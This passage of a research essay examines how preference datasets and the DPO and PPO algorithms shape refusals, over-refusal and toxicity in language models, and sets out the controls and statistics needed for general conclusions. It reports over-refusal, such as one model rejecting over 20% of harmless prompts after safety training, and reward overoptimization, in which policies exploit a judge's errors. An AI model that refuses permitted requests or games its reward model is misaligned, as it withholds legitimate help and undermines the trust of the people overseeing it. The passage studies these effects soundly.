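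*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides a better test because it separates ethical refusals, which cite harm or inappropriateness, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to live data. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to almost 50,000 Arena comparisons.

| Type of response | Win rate overall | Win rate against a normal response |
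|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

(The win rate for normal responses is below 50% because some comparisons end in ties.)

Voters also penalized technical refusals, such as a response saying it can't look up today's weather, even though these withhold nothing toxic. The penalty for ethical refusals was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example when it involved illegal content. If voters mainly wanted harmful material, that penalty would probably have been larger. Both results suggest that voters dislike refusals, especially unnecessary ones.

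A user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), also fits this explanation. Participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals. Of the alternatives to full compliance, partial compliance drew the least negative reactions. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained almost none.

Ethical refusals won only half as often as technical ones, perhaps because they sound like a lecture or because some voters wanted what the model withheld. Movva and colleagues found a separate penalty for avoiding sexual role-play, which also suggests that some voters wanted particular content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena votes did not favour less harmful responses, unlike the labels in two other human-feedback datasets. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made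 up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. But these users usually saw only one response, so they couldn't compare a refusal with an answer.

The evidence is stronger for a dislike of refusals than for a general preference for toxic answers, but both probably play a part. None of these studies compared toxic answers with non-toxic answers that also comply with the request, which would be a decisive test.

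In either case, the votes seem to be a large part of the problem. Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena pairs in which voters had preferred a harmful response to a refusal, leaving the prompts and responses unchanged. They reported a 37% gain on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, with no loss of overall performance. However, this result concerns reward models, so it doesn't show how often a policy trained on the corrected pairs would refuse.

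A different judge might have voted differently on the same responses. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) reports that AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than users do, but finds no such difference for technical refusals. Datasets labelled by GPT-4 might therefore encourage refusals that Arena votes discourage. The high safety scores for Nectar and UltraFeedback are consistent with this, but AlpacaFarm's are not, because the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained on human labels. Safety also fell, to 87.5, when Ivison and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback's ShareGPT prompts, which came from ChatGPT users, even though GPT-4 had judged the responses.

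### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

Even when every label favours refusing, DPO can make a model refuse less. The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the DPO loss falls as intended but the chosen responses become less probable on average:

average of log π_after(y_c | x) < average of log π_before(y_c | x)

As in the sourdough example, training can lower the loss while both responses in a pair lose probability to some other response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this displacement benign if the other response is about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it is much worse, for example because it means the opposite.

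They first produced the catastrophic kind by training models on a single prompt, which gave a statement to agree or disagree with, and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more probable included "No" and "Never".

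The explanation lies in how a model represents words. Each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose, to simplify, that each vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−2, 1). The difference is (1, −1), which points towards agreement, because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No". How much this push helps any other word depends on the product of its vector with the difference:

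"Yes" = (2, 0): 2 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = 2

"Nope" = (−2, 0): −2 · 1 + 0 · (−1) = −2

Training away from "Never" thus helps "Yes" and hurts "Nope", although "Nope" is much closer to the answer that the label favours.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing could happen with refusals. They used two chat models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model's scores determined the chosen response. The researchers then ran DPO on the pairs, with no attempt to keep the models helpful.

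On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, and training the model away from one of them also made it less likely to refuse in general. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals caused a similar drop.

To find harmful pairs in advance, they developed the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score:

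CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the model's internal vectors as it processes the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term is their inner product, which is large when the sums are long and point the same way. The second term is the squared length of H_c. A higher score means the model's representations of the two responses are more alike.

The CHES score predicted likelihood displacement on two general datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by score and trained on separate groups of 512. In all three models tested, chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the groups with low scores, they became more probable. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Likelihood displacement therefore replicates across datasets, but its size depends on which pairs they contain. The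 experiments don't show whether the displacement on these two datasets was catastrophic, because the researchers didn't measure which responses gained probability.

The number of words that differ between paired responses was a poor predictor of displacement in these experiments, so the many near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF don't necessarily make it especially prone to displacement. The audit found that DPO on HH-RLHF produced many refusals, so any displacement there didn't prevent models from learning to refuse. Those models had first been trained to imitate the chosen responses, and they had no earlier tendency to refuse that DPO could weaken.

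Training on only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO caused no displacement when the responses came from a varied set of other models and had human labels.

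This qualifies the earlier finding that DPO works best on a model's own responses. When a model already refuses most harmful requests, its own responses may offer too little contrast. *More is Less* (2025) reports the opposite result for 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, where training on a model's own responses made it much safer than training on responses from other sources. One possible reason is that these models, which had just gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, still answered enough harmful requests to produce pairs with a clear contrast. The study also used a high-quality reward model to choose between the responses.

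### How much depends on the starting model

The starting model's earlier safety training can matter as much as the preference dataset. On XSTest, adding HH-RLHF's harmless part raised GPT-2's F1 score from almost zero to 60. TÜLU 2 started at 85.3, so it could have gained at most 15 points from any dataset. The two studies detected refusals differently, but that can't account for such a large difference. Testing only GPT-2 would therefore make HH-RLHF's effect on refusals look much larger than testing only TÜLU 2.

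Earlier safety training limits how much a model can gain, but it doesn't reliably prevent losses. TÜLU 2 lost more than 24 points after training on 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena. *EvalTree* found toxic prompts in under 5% of Arena comparisons, so if the share was similar in those pairs, at most about 1,000 had a toxic prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half of its refusals in an experiment designed to increase them.

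Over-refusal also depends on the starting model. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), researchers ran DPO on several chat models with growing numbers of pairs from Egida, a safety dataset in which the chosen responses are refusals. On OR-Bench, most models rejected about as many harmless prompts as before. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose rejection rate rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% with almost 4,000. It was also the safest model in the study. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about the same size, stayed stable even with the largest training sets. Safety also varied by model in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, where the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, resisted only about 75% of harmful prompts, while the larger ones resisted more than 90% after the same training.

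The models that write the responses also matter. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) built DPO datasets from records of AI agents carrying out tasks. None of the open-weight models tried first behaved safely often enough to supply the needed examples, and the records eventually came from 27 models.

To separate the effect of the dataset from that of the starting model, researchers would have to train several starting models, with and without earlier safety training, on each of several datasets. They would also have to report refusals, over-refusals and toxic text separately. None of these studies did all of this. Chehbouni and colleagues came closest to reporting the three measures this way, but they used variants of a single dataset. Ivison and colleagues compared many datasets, but they used one starting model and a combined score.

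## How can one dataset's quirks pass for a general safety result, and how can a study tell?

Ivison and colleagues also used their combined safety score to compare PPO with DPO on five datasets. PPO scored 2.3 points higher on average, but almost all of that lead comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. They list safety, along with reasoning and coding, among the areas where PPO improves on DPO most. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's in four of their six categories.

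| Preference dataset | Safety | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | +12.1 | −2.7 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.6 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Nectar | −0.7 | −8.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | +2.3 | −2.5 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Average without the most extreme dataset | −0.2 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +2.0 |

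The most extreme dataset is Arena for safety and Nectar for the other three categories. Without Arena, DPO leads on safety by 0.2 points, which is too little to matter.

A team that used only two of these five datasets could have found either PPO or DPO ahead on safety, depending on which two it picked. Of the ten possible pairs, five put PPO ahead, four put DPO ahead, and one gives a tie. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem that many factors besides real superiority can make a method look better.

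### What the Arena result may still show

The Arena result may be real even though it doesn't generalize. Training on the Arena votes lowered the starting model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, about half the drop. This suggests the narrower claim that PPO preserves more of a model's initial safety when preference data push the model towards less safe behaviour.

The other four datasets can't test that claim, because neither algorithm lowered the safety score on any of them. A 12-point lead was also impossible on these datasets, since DPO scored at least 91.9 out of 100 on each and PPO could have led by at most 8.1 points.

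PPO may have lost less safety than DPO on Arena because its training there was short and it learned less from the votes. DPO went through the data three times, while PPO went through the prompts once, at 64 prompts per step. That gave PPO about 950 steps on the datasets with 60,908 pairs, but only about 320 on Arena, which has 20,465. Ivison and colleagues mention that PPO needs about 900 steps to converge.

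On Arena, DPO raised the instruction-following score by 6.6 points and PPO raised it by 5.5, which is some evidence that PPO didn't simply stop halfway. If it had, one would expect about half of DPO's gain as well as half of its safety loss, although the two needn't develop at the same pace. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help test this. So would running PPO on the 2024 Arena votes, where DPO lowered the safety score even more.

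### Truthfulness and the Nectar run

PPO trails by 2.5 points on average in truthfulness, but it trails by 8.0 on Nectar and leads by 2.2 on UltraFeedback. The direction is more stable than it was for safety, since PPO stays behind by 1.1 to 3.7 points whichever dataset is left out. A developer who expected to lose 2.5 points by choosing PPO could still be badly wrong about a particular dataset.

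PPO's largest leads over DPO in reasoning and coding also come from Nectar. DPO on Nectar raised truthfulness by 11.5 points but lowered coding by 6.1 and reasoning by 2.0. PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 points and did not lower coding or reasoning. Three of the averages in the table therefore depend heavily on the same DPO run, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings about the algorithms.

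It is unclear why DPO improved truthfulness so much on Nectar. Ivison and colleagues used a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions, but they don't mention removing them from Nectar, which draws on several of the same collections. If test questions remained in Nectar, DPO might have benefited more than PPO because it trains the policy directly on the stored answers. However, DPO on UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA prompts alone didn't raise the truthfulness score.

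PPO's truthfulness lead over DPO on UltraFeedback also depends on the models used. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model of the same size, PPO scored 1.8 points lower than DPO instead of 2.2 points higher. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO was ahead again, by 1.4 points. The preference data were the same throughout, so differences between datasets can't explain all the variation in a table like this one.

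### Too many differences at once

The Arena result is easy to explain after the fact because Arena differs from the other four datasets in three ways, each of which fits the 12-point lead equally well. Arena is the only dataset whose labels are votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, and the only one whose prompts all came from those visitors. It also has about a third as many pairs as the others.

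Suppose a researcher tries to separate the explanations by giving each dataset a number for each of five features:

effect = a + b₁ · prompts + b₂ · responses + b₃ · judges + b₄ · size + b₅ · date

Five datasets give five equations for six unknowns, so infinitely many sets of values would fit the results perfectly, even if the features were independent of one another. The whole Arena effect could be due to the voters in one set and to the number of pairs in another. In reality, a feature such as "prompts" would need many numbers, which adds still more unknowns.

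A dataset's date matters because later datasets usually contain responses from stronger chatbots, and their judges have had longer to get used to such chatbots. A refusal that seemed reasonable to a crowdworker in 2022 might annoy a visitor who has since seen a better answer to the same kind of question.

Shen and colleagues point out that preference datasets vary in subject matter, size, collection procedure and how people or models generated them. In their experiments, they changed the number of pairs and the share of flipped labels within each dataset. This is a sounder way to measure the effect of size than comparing a large dataset with a small one from a different source.

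### AlpacaFarm, almost a controlled comparison

The AlpacaFarm data come close to isolating the effect of the labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write responses to 10,000 instructions, then had crowdworkers and language models, including GPT-4, choose between the responses.

Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on the human-labelled and the GPT-4-labelled versions. With GPT-4's labels, the model scored higher on instruction-following (46.3 against 44.5) and lower on safety (89.5 against 90.7). But the GPT-4 version also has more pairs (19,465 against 9,686), so DPO took about twice as many steps on it, and the comparison can't show whether GPT-4's preferences make a model more capable and less safe. Both versions lowered safety from 91.8, and the larger drop could come from more training on similar responses. Using only the pairs that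 appear in both versions would have ruled out that explanation.

Dubois and colleagues ran a closer comparison using PPO. Crowdworkers judged every policy against the same older OpenAI model, so the judges stayed the same whichever labels a policy was trained on.

| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
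| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| None (SFT model) | 44% |

The labels alone seem to have made a difference of up to 12 points. The comparison slightly favours the human labels because the judges came from the same small pool of crowdworkers who labelled the training data.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how the choice of labels can hide a safety problem. With labels from humans or the noisy simulated annotators, the win rate rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. This overoptimization did not appear with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO under the GPT-4 labels, whereas people had preferred PPO. A team that used only the GPT-4 labels could have concluded that optimizing hard against a reward model is harmless.

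Dubois and colleagues suspect that human labels lead to more overoptimization partly because people are less consistent. They compared single judgements with the majority of three others and found an average error of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues later found on AlpacaFarm that flipping a quarter of the labels made a barely visible decline obvious.

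However, the judges in this experiment changed along with the labels. People judged the policies trained on human labels, and GPT-4 judged the policies trained on its own. Consistent labels may produce a reward model that is harder to exploit, or quality may have fallen without GPT-4 detecting it, because the policy was exploiting mistakes that GPT-4 makes too. To decide between these explanations, people would have to judge the policy trained on GPT-4's labels at several stages of training, and the 50% in the table covers only one.

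### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why DPO on the Arena votes makes a model less safe, a team could build three versions of the dataset.

| Version | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arena | Arena's chatbots | Visitors |
| Relabelled | Arena | Arena's chatbots | Paid annotators |
| Regenerated | Arena | The starting model | The same paid annotators |

If safety falls after training on the original version but not the relabelled one, the visitors' votes caused the drop. If it falls after training on the relabelled version but not the regenerated one, the chatbots' responses contributed to the drop. The team shouldn't compare the regenerated version directly with the original, because both the responses and the judges differ.

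An experiment in *DCRM*, described earlier, is a good example of relabelling. It kept the same responses from Gemma and Mistral and changed only the rule for choosing between them. One version improved a model and the other made it worse, and only the labels or random variation between runs can explain the difference.

Changing only the source of the responses is harder. For its single-source datasets, *DCRM* sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For the mixed dataset, it took one response from Gemma and one from Mistral, so the selection method changed along with the source. The average reward gaps were similar for the Gemma, Mistral and mixed datasets, so the selection method may not have mattered much, but sampling the same number of responses for every dataset would have been better.

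The versions also need the same number of pairs and training steps. Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each, the size of their UltraFeedback data, but couldn't enlarge Arena, which had only 20,465. Cutting the other four datasets to 20,465 pairs would have ruled out size as an explanation for Arena's result, though it would have made the policies trained on them a little worse.

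A study should give each algorithm the same number of tuning runs on every dataset. Ivison and colleagues tuned PPO and DPO in pilot experiments on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the chosen settings everywhere. On those two datasets, the algorithms differ by at most 2.2 points in the first table. All six larger gaps are on Arena, Nectar and StackExchange, where they had tuned neither algorithm. With so few datasets this could be a coincidence, but a setting that suits UltraFeedback and is wrong for DPO on Nectar would produce this kind of result.

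A team should also repeat each run, changing more than the random seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that in deep learning, the random starting weights cause only a small part of the variation in scores, much less than how the data is divided into training and test sets. In preference training, each repeat could use a different set of test prompts and a different random sample of the dataset, such as another 60,908 of HH-RLHF's 158,530 pairs.

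The judge should be unrelated to whoever labelled the data, since related judges tend to favour models trained on their own preferences. For a claim about safety, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions, and the paper should report refusals, over-refusals and toxic text separately. If the Arena scores had been separated this way, we would know whether PPO preserved refusals or avoided hateful text.

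Finally, readers need the result for each dataset as well as the average. Readers can trace the 2.3-point safety lead to Arena only because Ivison and colleagues published all the scores. Djuhera and colleagues also report each dataset separately, but none of their 14 benchmarks measures refusals or toxic text, so one of the most careful recent comparisons of preference datasets can't show whether a model refuses the right requests.

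Testing five datasets with two algorithms and three repeats means training 30 policies. At the speeds that Ivison and colleagues report for a 13-billion-parameter model, with about ten hours for each reward model, the runs would take about eight weeks one after another on the same hardware, not counting any tuning.

### Datasets as a sample

Even a perfectly controlled study supports conclusions only about the datasets it used. Linguists and psychologists have discussed this problem since the 1960s, when the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised it for experiments with words. In 1973, Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

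*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Coleman's thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. An experimenter picks some of each at random, tests many people on them and finds that nouns are easier. Another experimenter picks different words and finds that verbs are easier. Both results are statistically significant and would probably hold for new participants tested on the same words, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

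The words chosen for a study should be treated as a random effect, because other words would have given other results. Treating them as a fixed effect wrongly assumes that the choice makes no difference to the conclusion. The same applies to preference datasets. Testing on ten times as many prompts gives a more precise comparison of PPO and DPO on the datasets in the study, but it doesn't show how they would compare on others.

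This mistake is especially easy to make with language models, because seemingly harmless changes can greatly affect their answers. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right 48% of the time with one wording and 76% with another that meant the same. With 500 trials per wording, chance alone would explain only a few percentage points of the difference.

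Brain researchers have often made the same mistake. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) contrast two possible titles for a study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, although their analysis usually justifies only the first. In 63 of 100 randomly sampled brain-imaging experiments, the researchers used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalize beyond them. Westfall and colleagues knew of no study reporting new findings that had treated both participants and stimuli as random samples.

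In their simulations with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, allowing for moderate differences between stimuli reduced the apparent strength of an effect, relative to its uncertainty, by 67% on average. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the reduction was only 17%. Cross-dataset studies of preference training resemble the first case because they use hundreds or thousands of test prompts but only a handful of datasets.

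### From five datasets to ten

The remedy is to include differences between datasets in the calculation. Let dⱼ be the measured difference between PPO and DPO on dataset j:

dⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

Here μ is the average difference over the population of datasets, uⱼ is how far dataset j departs from that average, and eⱼ is noise from the training runs and test prompts. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because μ is fixed and uⱼ is random. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) uses such models in another part of machine learning, with the algorithm as the fixed effect and the benchmark as the random one.

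Suppose the noise eⱼ has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If we ignore uⱼ, the 95% interval for PPO's average safety lead is 2.3 ± 1.96 · 1.5/√5, or about 1.0 to 3.6, which looks convincing. But the five measured leads have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, far more than such noise would produce. If we use that standard deviation instead, the interval is −4.6 to 9.1, which includes zero.

The next table applies this calculation to all four categories. The last column shows what the interval would be with ten datasets, if the average and the spread stayed the same.

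| Category | Average lead of PPO | Standard deviation | 95% interval, five datasets | 95% interval, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.3 | 5.5 | −4.6 to 9.1 | −1.7 to 6.2 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | 3.6 | −7.0 to 2.0 | −5.1 to 0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | 2.4 | −1.7 to 4.3 | −0.4 to 3.0 |
| Coding | +2.9 | 2.4 | −0.1 to 5.9 | 1.2 to 4.6 |

With five datasets, every interval includes zero. PPO's overall lead across all six categories is statistically significant, but its safety lead is not. Doubling the number of datasets makes each interval 42% narrower, partly because the spread is divided by √10 instead of √5, and partly because the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.26, since ten values give a better estimate of the spread. Ten datasets would be enough to confirm the coding lead, but confirming a safety lead of this size would take about 26.

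The safety interval is also the least trustworthy of the four. The formula assumes that the leads are normally distributed, but four of the five are within a point of zero and the fifth is 12.1. The choice of algorithm may make no difference to safety on most datasets and a large difference on a few. In that case no average would be very useful, and a developer would need to know which kind of dataset they have.

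The model also helps a team decide how to spend a fixed number of runs. With n datasets and k repeats on each, the variance of the average lead is

variance = (variance of u)/n + (variance of e)/(n · k)

Repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose u and e both have a standard deviation of 3 points. Five datasets with three runs each give the average a standard error of 1.5 points. Fifteen datasets with one run each take about as much compute and reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Adding datasets therefore supports a general claim better than adding repeats. The team still needs repeats on at least some datasets to separate real differences between datasets from noise.

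### Are public datasets a sample of anything?

Researchers released the preference data they happened to have, and others used the datasets that were easy to obtain, so the public datasets aren't a random sample. Several also share prompts or judges, so ten datasets may carry much less information than ten independent ones. A 95% interval calculated from them doesn't have a literal 95% chance of covering the true value for preference data in general.

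The choice of datasets can also favour one of the methods being compared. Ivison and colleagues first ran DPO on all their datasets. They then compared it with PPO on the best dataset from each type of source, the second-best overall, and the 2023 Arena data. Choosing datasets on which DPO had done well tends to include some where it did well by chance. If this had any effect, it made PPO's overall lead look smaller than it is.

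Psycholinguists had a similar argument about words. As Schuurman (2011) summarizes, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, and Raaijmakers in a later paper pointed out that Clark's criticism assumes experimenters sample words randomly and independently, which they often don't. If they carefully match the words in the two conditions, or give the same words to different people in different conditions, most of the bias disappears and the simpler analysis is enough. Relabelling a dataset is a form of matching, since each response appears under both sets of labels.

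Some conclusions don't need a random sample of datasets. One dataset is enough to refute a claim that something always happens. Even if Arena is unusual, its result shows that ordinary preference data can remove much of a model's earlier safety. A relabelling experiment can show what caused an effect on one dataset, but not how common that cause is elsewhere.

Agreement between very different datasets is also some evidence that a finding is general. PPO led in coding whether the preferences came from votes on question-and-answer sites, votes by Arena visitors, crowdworkers' choices or GPT-4's judgements. A quirk of one kind of judge can't easily explain all of those leads.

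The intervals are still useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty about a new dataset. Well-known English chat datasets already disagree by this much, even though some derive from the same earlier datasets, so a wider population that includes specialised or private data probably varies more.

### Large models trained on private data

Researchers can't sample the preference data that matters most for AI safety, which is the data used to train frontier models. Djuhera and colleagues noted in 2025 that the makers of most frontier models don't disclose their preference pairs, often because of licences or intellectual property. In 2024, Shen and colleagues observed that reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give few or no details about it.

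Developers' recent reports on smaller or specialised models give more detail about methods. The 2026 reports on Mistral's Ministral 3 and Amazon's Rufus-Air describe training in which the policy wrote new responses and a reward model judged them. Findings about DPO on stored pairs may therefore not apply to these models, but the reward model can still pass on quirks in the preference data it was trained on.

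Rufus-Air has at least eight times as many parameters as the models in most of the direct comparisons, and its results still depended on which dataset supplied the prompts. This is evidence that the choice of data still matters in larger models. However, the comparison varied prompts rather than human labels, and it measured skills rather than refusals.

A result from one small model may not hold even for another small model. Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training while keeping the same 70-billion-parameter reward model. The average score fell by 0.4 points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and by 6.9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, whose reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. They don't report repeated runs, so the larger drop may have come from a single failed run. But if the same change of data can affect two similar models so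 differently, nobody can confidently predict its effect on a model many times larger.

Larger models could reduce some problems. Ivison and colleagues found that policies trained against the 70-billion-parameter reward model tolerated a weaker KL penalty than those trained against the 13-billion-parameter one, which suggests that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Larger models could also make other problems worse if a more capable policy finds the remaining errors faster. Private preference data may contain better refusals than HH-RLHF and fewer votes against refusing than Arena, or it may have its own peculiarities that outsiders have had no chance to notice.

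Only the developers can test this directly. They could relabel part of their own preference data, retrain a model on it and measure refusals, over-refusals and toxic text before and after. They could also publish the results for each part of the data without releasing any of the pairs.
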